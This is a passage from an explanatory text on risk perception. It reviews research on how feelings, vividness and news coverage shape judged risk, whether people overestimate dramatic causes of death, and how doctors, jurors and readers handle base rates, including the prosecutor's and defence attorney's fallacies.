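If a 1% chance gets the same weight for both prizes, the weight cancels, so anyone who prefers a certain $50 to a certain kiss should also prefer a 1% chance of $50 to a 1% chance of a kiss. This holds even for people who give small probabilities far too much weight. The preference can reverse only if the 1% chance gets more weight for the kiss than for the money. Suppose someone values a kiss at 80% of $50, and treats a 1% chance as worth 10% of the kiss but only 5% of the money. They would then prefer the chance of a kiss, because it is worth 8% of the value of $50 to them, while the chance of money is worth 5%.

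Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that the mere possibility of a thrilling or dreadful outcome produces most of the feeling, and that raising its probability from small to large adds little. In another of their experiments, probability had less effect on how much people would pay to avoid an electric shock than on how much they would pay to avoid losing $20. If people respond to real hazards this way, cutting a dreaded risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 might do little to calm them.

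The kiss experiment did not replicate. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated it with 7,218 people. When the chance of receiving the prize was 1%, 47% chose the kiss, and when it was certain, 51% did, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the original. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists no other attempt. The original result came from 40 people and only just reached significance, so chance is a simpler explanation than the possibility that a film star's kiss appeals less in some places than it did to the original participants, making it a poor test of strong feeling. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on electric shocks, which is more relevant to hazards.

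Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) provide better evidence for the general idea in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount that student had named for it.

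Take a student who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are

fever: 0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs

insomnia: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs

Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should choose the drug that may cause insomnia, while someone who ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome should choose the one that may cause fever. Students picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time when choosing between money losses, but 49% of the time when choosing between drugs. On average, they made opposite choices in the two versions 46% of the time.

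That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because careless answers alone would produce many reversals, and two unrelated sets of coin tosses would disagree half the time. Another experiment in the same paper provides more useful evidence. Pachur and colleagues tracked what information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig ask whether people facing such outcomes ignore probabilities altogether or only distort them. *A pandemic-related affect gap in risky decisions for self and others* (Makani, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has since extended the research to the pandemic and to choices made for other people.

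The experimenters told these students the probabilities, so none of them misjudged one. Strong feelings can apparently change what people do about a risk without changing their estimate of it.

### When judged probability itself changes

Naming a cause can raise the probability people give for an event. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question already included such floods. The insurance study had the same structure, but it measured how much people would pay instead of asking for a probability. The earthquake helps people see how so many could drown, which a more colourful description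 of the water would not do.

People also judge an event more likely after imagining it, if it is easy to imagine. In 1985, Steven Sherman and three colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms had the opposite effect. A public health campaign that asks people to picture symptoms that are hard to imagine could therefore reassure them by mistake.

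A personal story can raise people's estimates of their own risk. In 2008 John de Wit, Enny Das and Raymond Vet gave men at risk of hepatitis B either one man's account of being infected or statistics about infection. Those who read the account thought their own risk was higher and were more willing to be vaccinated. The effect on willingness, 2.22 standard deviations, was the largest in Blondé and Girandola's collection and is almost certainly an overestimate. Two other experiments in the collection that compared stories with statistics found effects on attitudes of only −0.08 and 0.12. The hepatitis story may have worked because the man in it closely resembled its readers. *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* (2012) also suggests similarity as one reason why ordinary people in a news item sway viewers more than other speakers do, even though any speaker attracts attention.

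Vivid details may sometimes affect judgement only after a delay. In 1980 Robert Reyes and two colleagues gave mock jurors a drunk-driving case in which either the prosecution's or the defence's evidence contained vivid details. The details did not affect immediate judgements of guilt, but two days later the jurors leaned towards the side whose evidence had been vivid, presumably because they had forgotten more of the dull evidence. An experimenter who collects answers as soon as people finish reading would miss such an effect, and people seldom judge a real hazard within minutes of reading about it.

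## Do people overestimate dramatic causes of death?

People often misjudge how many deaths a cause produces by a factor of ten or more. It is much less certain that they overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as murder, and underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from one American study from the 1970s. Newspapers report dramatic deaths far out of proportion to how often they occur, but in later studies people's estimates did not follow newspaper coverage.

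### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death. The list included botulism (about two US deaths a year), heart disease (about 738,000), and broad categories such as all accidents and all disease. For each pair, they asked 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The researchers considered the League members some of the best-informed people in town.

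The students picked the deadlier cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but often wrong when the numbers were closer.

Some of the errors were large and widely shared. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average they thought accidents were about 25 times as deadly. Only 32% knew that suicide killed more people than homicide. Even a student who chose the right cause could be far out. Almost all of them knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes, but their average ratio was 356 to 1, when the true ratio was 1.4 to 1. (These averages are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the answers so that a few enormous numbers don't swamp the rest.)

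A wrong answer about a pair doesn't reveal which of the two causes the person misjudged. The researchers therefore asked another 74 students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause in a year. Few people have any idea how large such numbers are, so each student received one reference figure. The researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Lichtenstein and colleagues report these averages, among others:

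| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate, given the road figure | Average estimate, given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Students given the larger reference figure gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so the exact size of any estimate means little. But the two groups put the causes in nearly the same order.

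### Too high compared with what?

Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, a pattern that Lichtenstein and colleagues called the *primary bias*. On average, the group given the road-death figure overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that killed more. For the group given the electrocution figure, the dividing point was about 250 deaths a year.

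The researchers also found a *secondary bias*, which is what people usually mean when they say we exaggerate dramatic dangers. They measured it by drawing a curve through the estimates to show what students typically said about a cause of any given frequency. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer lay above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, which the researchers called "undramatic, quiet killers", lay below it.

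An estimate can be above the curve and still be too low. Students given the road-death figure estimated 8,441 homicide deaths a year, less than half the true number. Homicide still counts as overestimated because the curve, which shows the typical estimate for a cause that common, gives only about 4,000. For diabetes, the curve gives about 6,300, but the students estimated 2,138. They were badly wrong to think homicide was more common than diabetes, but they underestimated the deaths from both.

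Some causes of death don't fit the idea that people overestimate dramatic ones. Lightning is surely more dramatic than asthma, but estimates of lightning deaths were only about a third of the curve's value. Estimates of deaths from pregnancy, childbirth and abortion were almost three times the curve's value.

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought drama was only one possible reason for the secondary bias. Another is that students are young, so they may know more people who have died on the road than people who have died of a stroke. People may also neglect a base rate. Asthma rarely kills those who have it, but someone who judges only by that fact will underestimate asthma deaths, because many people have asthma. This error is related to the inverse fallacy, since it confuses the probability of dying if you have asthma with the probability that a death is due to asthma.

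In one experiment, warning people about these biases did not help. Twenty-nine students saw 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the earlier students' average answer for each pair. They also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable details can mislead. On average, 54% of them gave an answer closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52% of the 27 students who saw the same pairs without the explanation.

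### Murders in the newspaper

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly to blame. They went through the local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, for every other month of 1975 (184 days). It reported 9.6 times as many deaths by homicide as by suicide (278 and 29), although suicide was about 30% more common. Homicide also took up about 14 times as much space as suicide. The paper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, perhaps every one in the country on those days, and none from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis.

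In 1979 two of the researchers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, published a fuller study of newspaper coverage. They found about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, a later student project. The homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. By the mortality figures in the 1978 study, disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide.

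More recent counts show much the same imbalance. Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, compared American death records with articles in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Homicide's share of the coverage was about 31 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's share of the coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths (Nieman Lab, 2019).

Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues made a larger comparison for Our World in Data in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). They searched 2023 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News for the twelve leading causes of death in the United States, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. They counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude passing mentions such as those in obituaries. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports some of the results in *What do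 we die of?* (2025). Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths compared but 4.1% of the coverage of these causes in *The New York Times*. Terrorism accounted for less than 0.001% of deaths but 18% of that paper's coverage, and homicide for less than 1% of deaths but 52% of the coverage on Fox News.

These counts don't measure what readers believe. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to link the two by testing which features of a cause predicted how far its estimate lay from the curve. Of the eight features they tried, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor. But the two causes furthest above the curve, all accidents and motor vehicle accidents, also had the most reported deaths, so the correlation may depend heavily on them. The researchers had given one group the figure for motor vehicle accidents, so it was bound to lie well above a curve of underestimates.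 However, the other group, which wasn't given that figure, also put motor vehicle deaths at nearly six times the curve, so the supplied figure was not the whole explanation.

### How noise makes rare causes look overestimated

The primary bias could come from ordinary forgetfulness, without any effect of drama or news. Suppose three equally undramatic causes of death kill 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people a year, and six people estimate the toll of each. For each cause, three people remember the right figure. The other three mix up the causes, so one answers 100, one 1,000 and one 10,000.

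| Actual deaths | The six answers | Average (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (four people), 1,000 (one), 10,000 (one) | 316 |
| 1,000 | 100 (one), 1,000 (four), 10,000 (one) | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 (one), 1,000 (one), 10,000 (four) | 3,162 |

The average estimate is about three times too high for the rarest cause and three times too low for the most common, even though nobody in the example tends to guess high or low. Mistakes about the rarest cause can only be too high, because there is no rarer cause to confuse it with. Likewise, mistakes about the most common cause can only be too low. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

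If noise is responsible, the pattern should reverse when we group the judgements by answer instead of by cause. Six people in the table answered "100". Four of them were judging the cause that kills 100 people, one the cause that kills 1,000, and one the cause that kills 10,000. The geometric mean of the true figures behind these six answers is 316. Grouped this way, low answers are too low on average, which is the opposite of the primary bias.

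Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in real data. They asked 45 students in Berlin to estimate the number of deaths in Germany from each of Lichtenstein and colleagues' 41 causes. The students seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones when the researchers predicted the estimates from the true figures, but seemed to do the reverse when the researchers predicted the true figures from the estimates. The two curves were not perfect mirror images, so noise may not explain the whole pattern. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid writing very large numbers.

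The noise explanation also fits another result from the 1978 study. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the paired comparisons with English words, asking which of two words was more common in print and by how much. Students did not underestimate the large ratios between words as they had with causes of death, which the researchers took as evidence that people don't simply avoid large numbers. Everyone sees thousands of words a day, so memory for word frequencies should be less noisy, which would make estimates drift less towards the middle.

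But noise doesn't explain why particular causes lay above or below the curve. Random errors would put different causes too high in different groups of students, but the two groups' deviations from the curve had a correlation of 0.91. Something other than individual carelessness made both groups put diabetes far too low. The reason could have been that diabetes lacks drama, or any of the other explanations, including the students' age.

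### Friends, newspapers and dread

As well as asking for numerical estimates, Hertwig and colleagues had students in Berlin choose the deadlier cause in each of the original 106 pairs. They were right 71% of the time, like the students in Oregon. Remembered deaths predicted the Berlin students' choices better than mentions in print did.

To compare the two, the researchers turned each source of information into an exact prediction. They asked 40 other people how many deaths from each cause they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and assumed that participants would choose between two causes in proportion to these numbers:

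share choosing cause A = deaths recalled from A / (deaths recalled from A + deaths recalled from B)

If the 40 people recalled 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, for example, the formula predicts that 75% of participants will say heart disease kills more people. A similar formula used how often each cause appeared in German newspapers and other print media. Across these pairs and others made up of cancers and infections, predictions from people's own circles were typically off by about 20 percentage points, and predictions from print by about 27. The predictions from print were more accurate in one of the sets, the cancers.

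A model that added noise to the true frequencies also had a typical error of about 20 points, but it could never predict that most people would choose the wrong cause. Most people did so in 199 of 736 pairs, and a model based on the deaths people recalled in their own circles predicted 162 of these errors. This is good evidence that memories of actual people matter, although the same model also predicted errors in 74 other pairs that most people got right.

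Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, included feelings in the comparison. They asked 85 students in Basel about the 41 causes and another 33 about 24 kinds of cancer. Both groups reported how many deaths from each cause they could recall in their own social circle, and rated each cause for dread. The group given the 41 causes also counted the cases they remembered from news, films and novels.

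The researchers used three measures of risk. They asked which of two causes killed more people, which was the higher risk to die from, and how much money the government should spend, at most, to save one person from each. The table shows how often each predictor matched the students' answers:

| What students judged | Deaths in own circle | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more people | 74% | 54% |
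| Which cancer deserves more money | 60% | 62% |
| Which of the 41 causes kills more people | 82% | 77% |
| Which of the 41 causes deserves more money | 78% | 75% |
| Which of the 41 causes is the higher risk | 79% | 77% |

Deaths in people's own circles predicted their judgements of frequency better than dread did, both for the cancers and for the longer list of 41 causes. The two predicted judgements of risk and of how much the government should spend about equally well. When the researchers instead predicted the amounts themselves for the 41 causes, dread had much more weight than deaths in people's own circles for spending (0.82 against 0.24), but less for frequency (0.43 against 0.66). People may therefore want the government to spend more on a dreaded disease without believing that it kills more people.

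Cases from the media added nothing to the predictions once the researchers had taken the other two into account. When they added media cases to deaths in people's own circles, the combined number predicted choices less well. This second test is a little unfair, because students recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and 0.02 from their own circles, so media cases made up almost all of the combined number for floods. The first test avoids this problem by giving each source its own weight.

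The percentages in the table come from a minority of pairs, because most of these students knew nobody who had died of either cause in a given pair, or knew equally many victims of both. Deaths in their own circles favoured one cause in only 29% of pairs from the longer list, and the researchers could compare all the predictors on about 20 pairs per student. The researchers think people judge by dread when they have no cases to judge from, and a model based on this idea was one of the two that described the most students. However, the study did not change anyone's memories or feelings, so it cannot show that either caused the answers.

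### Pachur's reanalysis

Lichtenstein and colleagues picked out the dramatic causes above the curve by eye and did not test whether dramatic causes as a group lay higher than quiet ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and also searched 816 articles for later studies that had used the same causes. Only the German study by Hertwig and colleagues and the Swiss study with 85 students had both frequency estimates and a measure of media coverage.

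Pachur used descriptions from the 1978 and 1979 papers to class 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and left suicide and pregnancy unclassified because neither paper had described them in those terms. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each cause seemed, and their ratings mostly agreed with the classification.

The analysis compares ranks instead of numbers of deaths. If r is a cause's place in a list of N causes, counting up from the rarest, then

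relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Counting up from the rarest, homicide was 29th of the 41 causes in the American death records, so its actual rank is 28/40, or 0.70. Students given the road figure placed it 34th, a judgement rank of 33/40, or 0.825. It came 39th by number of deaths reported in the *Register-Guard*, a media rank of 38/40, or 0.95. The students therefore ranked homicide 0.125 too high, and its rank in the newspaper was 0.25 too high. Diabetes had an actual rank of 0.80 and a judgement rank of 0.625, so students ranked it 0.175 too low.

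Pachur then tested whether these differences were greater for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones, after allowing for how common each cause was, and reported the result as a *Bayes factor*. This is how many times more probable the data are if drama makes a difference than if it makes none. It is a likelihood ratio, like the 47.5 for the burglar alarm, but it compares two theories about data. Values above 1 favour a difference and values below 1 favour none, but Pachur treats anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

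| Study | Bayes factor for media coverage | Bayes factor for judged frequency |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 0.217 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 0.217 |
| All three | 2,430 | 0.137 |

The pooled data provide very strong evidence that the media over-represent dramatic deaths. The German evidence looks weak when the analysis uses the two classes (1.9), but is much stronger when it uses the 250 people's ratings of drama (62).

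The original American study is the only one whose data favour an effect of drama on people's judgements. The pooled Bayes factor is 0.137, which means the data are about seven times as probable if drama has no effect as if it has one. Pachur calls this moderate evidence. Drama raised a cause's relative rank by 0.256 in the media and 0.032 in people's estimates, or about ten places and one place in a list of 41.

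Estimates for homicide and suicide illustrate the change from the 1978 results. German students estimated 1,603 deaths from suicide and 1,000 from homicide, while Swiss students estimated 300 and 50. The Swiss students got the order right even though they recalled an average of 80 homicides from the media and only 6 suicides. Their task was easier than the Americans', however, because suicide killed about 20 times as many people as homicide in Switzerland. They also thought asthma and homicide were equally common, when asthma killed more than twice as many people. They recalled no asthma deaths from the media, so the usual explanation, that news coverage distorts estimates, may be right in this case.

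Deaths in people's own circles predicted their estimates in all three studies, with a pooled Bayes factor of 120 for the link. The pooled Bayes factor for a link with media coverage was 0.17, which favours no link, although there was one in the American data. Both calculations allow for how common the causes really were. Pachur suggests that people remember cases from the news but set them aside because they know the news is a poor guide to how often something happens. That would be sensible, since deaths in people's own circles followed the death records more closely than media coverage did.

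Pachur notes that media coverage may still affect how worried people are, or which problems they think matter, without changing their estimates of how many people die.

### Is there really no effect of drama?

Pachur's measure is coarse because it uses ranks, which change only when an error is large enough to move one cause past another. Students given the road figure estimated 86,537 deaths from accidents, which put accidents first, ahead even of all disease. An estimate ten times as high would not have changed any rank. Pachur replies that ranks were sensitive enough to reveal the distortion in the media and the effect of drama in the 1978 estimates. That is a reasonable defence, but ranks could still have missed smaller distortions in the other two studies.

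Each study also contributes only one average estimate per cause, so the analysis has about 40 data points per study however many people took part. Averages can hide differences between people. For example, a minority who watch crime news every night might greatly overestimate murder without moving the average much. The German and Swiss researchers had also analysed their participants individually and reached similar conclusions, but the 1978 data can't be checked this way because the individual answers are no longer available.

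The way Pachur sorted the causes may have favoured the original study. Some of the descriptions came from passages in which Lichtenstein and colleagues listed the causes their students had overestimated and then called them sensational. Botulism is in the dramatic class only because of such a passage. Sorting causes partly by the 1978 errors makes it easier to find an effect of drama in the 1978 data. But the Bayes factor for those data was still 6.2 with the independent ratings, so the sorting alone does not account for the effect.

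A more serious problem is that only three studies had measured media coverage. In an appendix, Pachur adds eight more sets of estimates from American studies that had not. None of the eight gives even moderate evidence for an effect of drama, so it is unlikely that the German and Swiss results differ from the original simply because those students were European. But the Bayes factor for all eleven sets is 0.40, or 0.67 with the ratings of drama, both inconclusive. The estimated effect is also slightly larger than before, at 0.051, or about two places in the list. Its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about four places, and with the ratings it lies entirely above zero. The larger collection is therefore consistent with a small effect of drama on people's estimates, though one much smaller than the media's exaggeration of ten places.

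## Do doctors, jurors and news readers neglect base rates?

In written problems, doctors neglect a stated base rate about as badly as students do. With real patients, they have to estimate the base rate themselves, and their best-documented mistake is estimating it far too high. Mock jurors more often give too little weight to new evidence than neglect the base rate. News readers who aren't told a base rate guess one, and in the one experiment on a live news story, their guesses were about right on average, though most individual guesses were wrong.

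### When nobody states the base rate

People given the cab problem are told that 15% of the cabs are Blue, but a doctor whose patient has a cough has to estimate how common pneumonia is from textbooks, colleagues and the patients she remembers. The surveys of causes of death suggest how wrong such estimates can be.

A doctor may also know things about a patient that the base rate doesn't include. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* points out that a prior probability should reflect everything a person knows before the new evidence arrives, so it need not equal the base rate. A doctor who has listened to a patient's chest before ordering an x-ray has good reason to start with a probability of pneumonia well above or below the base rate.

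The right base rate can also change quickly. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid coronavirus test detects 80% of infections and gives a false alarm for 2% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test finds 4 of them and gives about 200 false alarms, so 2.0% of positive results are correct. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, it finds 800 and gives 180 false alarms, so 81.6% of positive results are correct.

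Because the likelihood ratio is 40 in both cases, a doctor who says 82% when the true figure is 2% may have applied Bayes' rule correctly but used last winter's prevalence. Her answer alone isn't enough to tell whether she neglected the base rate or assumed a different one.

### Wrong starting points and wrong revisions

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, separated these errors by asking practitioners to estimate the chance of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The 553 participants were American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). Each gave estimates for four short cases, and a panel of physicians worked out which probabilities the published evidence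 supported.

For each practitioner, the researchers then divided the odds after the test by the odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio the person had in effect applied. The table shows the median answers, with the published evidence in brackets:

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | Likelihood ratio applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest x-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) |
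| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9.0 (9.0) |

The urine case described a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. The typical revision was about right, but it was applied to a wrong starting estimate. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises a starting estimate of 1% to about 8%, and one of 20% to 69%. The accuracy of the typical revision is less impressive given how much the revisions varied. The median ratio was about 5 among residents and 17 among fully trained doctors, and even the middle half of the residents ranged from about 2 to 44.

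The stress test case, about a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain and no risk factors, shows the reverse. The typical starting estimate of 10% was too high, but with the correct likelihood ratio it would have risen only to 18% to 23%. Most of the error in the final estimate of 70% therefore came from revising too far after the test result.

That revision looks like base-rate neglect, since someone who forgot the starting estimate and went by the test alone would answer between 67% and 73%. But people could also reach that answer by using the starting estimate and greatly overestimating the accuracy of stress tests, and the survey did not ask how accurate they thought the tests were. Complete neglect fits the mammogram answers much less well, because it predicts at least 93% and the median was 50%. With a starting estimate of 5%, a positive mammogram of the published accuracy would justify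 an answer between 41% and 63%. A negative mammogram should have cut the odds to a quarter or less of their starting value, but the typical practitioner didn't change the estimate at all.

The survey also included the Harvard medical test problem, which states the base rate. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The same practitioners who had adjusted their own estimate in the mammogram case ignored a base rate they were given.

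*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found much the same among 414 family physicians in Istanbul. These physicians too answered 95% to the problem with a stated base rate, and they overestimated the chance of disease at every stage of six other cases. Before a screening test for cervical cancer, their median estimate was 5%, about 500 times the published figure of 0.01%.

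Morgan and colleagues conclude that most of the overestimation came from starting estimates. Lessons in natural frequencies, like the one that helped gynaecologists with the mammogram problem, teach people to combine numbers correctly, but they won't help a doctor who starts by estimating that 50 women in 1,000 have breast cancer when the true number is 2 or 3.

However, some of these estimates may be less mistaken than they seem. Residents and doctors at teaching hospitals often treat sicker people than the published figures describe. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that doctors also raise their stated probabilities because missing a disease is worse than treating one that isn't there. One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Someone who thinks this way may give a number to mean "I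 would treat this patient". After a negative chest x-ray, 73% of the practitioners said they would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia.

The published answers used to score people's estimates can also be wrong. Ataç and colleagues put the chance of COVID-19 at 45–56% before a laboratory test and 0.04% after a negative result. Both figures can be right only if the test misses no more than about 1 infection in 2,000, which is not realistic for a swab test. But errors like this can't explain a 500-fold overestimate of the chance of cervical cancer.

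### Are doctors sure of their wrong answers?

Hefter and colleagues gave eight medical test problems to 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students. Each problem stated the prevalence and the test's accuracy in percentages. The share of wrong answers ranged from 65% on a problem about bowel cancer to 93% on one about a laboratory test for the coronavirus. Four of the problems were multiple choice with four options, and participants got 74% of these wrong on average, compared with the 75% expected from blind guessing.

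Participants also rated their certainty from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted the rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Hefter and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign of misconceptions (wrong beliefs held with confidence) rather than gaps in knowledge.

On the hardest problem, 74% of participants gave a wrong answer and were at least slightly sure of it. But because about 81% of all answers were wrong, the average score would be negative even if people were quite unsure. If every correct answer came with the full certainty of 4, the wrong answers would need an average certainty of (0.19 × 4 + 0.73) / 0.81, or a little under 2, to produce the overall average of −0.73. That is an upper limit, and 2 is the middle of the scale, so the average wrong answer came with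 moderate confidence at most.

Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, averaging −0.15 compared with −1.24. All 11 residents had negative scores, as did 10 of the 19 more senior doctors. Years of seeing test results confirmed or overturned might teach doctors to take prevalence into account, or hospitals might promote doctors who reason well. With only 30 doctors, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

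### From written cases to patients

All of these doctors answered questions on paper or a screen. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, also used written cases but left out the base rates. They asked 68 residents at the University of Chicago to judge how likely various diseases were in five patients, and then how common each disease was in their hospital. For 21 of 27 diagnoses, residents who thought a disease was more common also tended to think it more likely in the patient.

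Residents do seem to use their own base rates, but the link was weak. The researchers measured it as a slope, which should be near 1 for a Bayesian whose beliefs they had recorded perfectly. The 27 slopes average about 0.04. Careless estimates of prevalence would flatten the slopes, so this average doesn't measure how much weight residents gave to base rates, and Rottman and colleagues say they can't tell whether residents used their beliefs enough. The residents' prevalence estimates correlated at about 0.6 with hospital records, and third-year residents were no more accurate than first-year ones.

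Details that should make no difference can also sway residents. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave some cases extra symptoms that were typical of a disease but just as common in the alternatives. The extra symptoms nearly tripled the odds that a resident would diagnose the disease.

Evidence from actual patients is scarcer. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead compared doctors' estimates of the chance of pneumonia with the results of chest x-rays. The estimates were higher for symptoms that predicted pneumonia, and several reviewers took this as proof that doctors use base rates. Rottman and colleagues disagree, because doctors could give such estimates just by knowing which symptoms matter. The doctors also greatly overestimated how many patients had pneumonia.

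*Experience and confidence in health technologies* reports how likely people in western Kenya thought malaria was before and after a real malaria test for themselves or their children. Among those who tested negative, 61% had thought malaria "very likely" beforehand, and 14% still did afterwards. They clearly took the result into account, but "very likely" doesn't give a numerical probability, so nobody can check whether they changed their minds by the right amount.

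Software can also supply a base rate without stating it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in Britain decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten vague symptoms. They had read that colds are the most common human disease and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue. Before they saw any advice from the software, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers count this as little neglect because people chose dengue less often than colds, but that standard seems lenient for such a rare disease.

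Participants then saw an AI classifier's diagnosis and could change their answers. With a classifier trained on equal numbers of each disease, the rate fell to about 50 dengue answers per 100 colds. With one trained mostly on dengue cases, it rose to about 110. People using the second classifier also chose dengue more often as the experiment went on, even before they saw its advice. This may be trust in the software rather than base-rate neglect, since someone who assumes the classifier accounts for dengue's rarity would have good reason to follow it.

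### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, described a murder in which the victim wounded the killer with a knife. The killer has a blood type shared by 1 person in 100. A detective notices a bandage on one of the victim's neighbours and puts the chance that the neighbour is guilty at 10%. The neighbour turns out to have the same blood type as the killer. The problem is to estimate how likely the neighbour now is to be guilty.

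A guilty man is certain to match and an innocent one has a 1% chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 9, which makes the posterior odds 100 to 9, or a 92% probability of guilt.

Someone who commits the *prosecutor's fallacy* would answer 99%, because they treat the 1% chance that an innocent man would match as the chance that a man who matches is innocent. Like the inverse fallacy, this confuses two conditional probabilities and leaves out the prior. The error is small here, but it would be large if the detective had put the chance of guilt at 1% before the blood test. The right answer would then be about 50%, and the prosecutor would still say 99%.

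The *defence attorney's fallacy* starts from the fact that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have this blood type. The neighbour is only one of them, the argument goes, so the match means almost nothing. A chance of 1 in 2,000 would be correct if the police had picked him at random from the whole city. But they suspected him because of the bandage, and few of the other 2,000 people live near the victim and have a fresh wound. (Lawyers don't always keep to the fallacy named after their side. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence attorneys have used the prosecutor's fallacy too.)

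Thompson and Schumann gave this case to 73 students, along with both arguments. The defence argument convinced 69% of them and the prosecution argument 29%. Two-thirds said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate at all, and only three students ever answered 99%. The average answer was 28%, far below 92%. Most students erred by staying far too close to the prior.

The wording of the evidence affected which mistake people made. In another experiment, 144 students read about a robbery in which a hair from the robber's ski mask matched the suspect's. Some read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 22% of them committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and 4% of them committed the fallacy. On average, students raised their estimates of the probability of guilt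 from 25% to 63%. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate gave an average of 93%.

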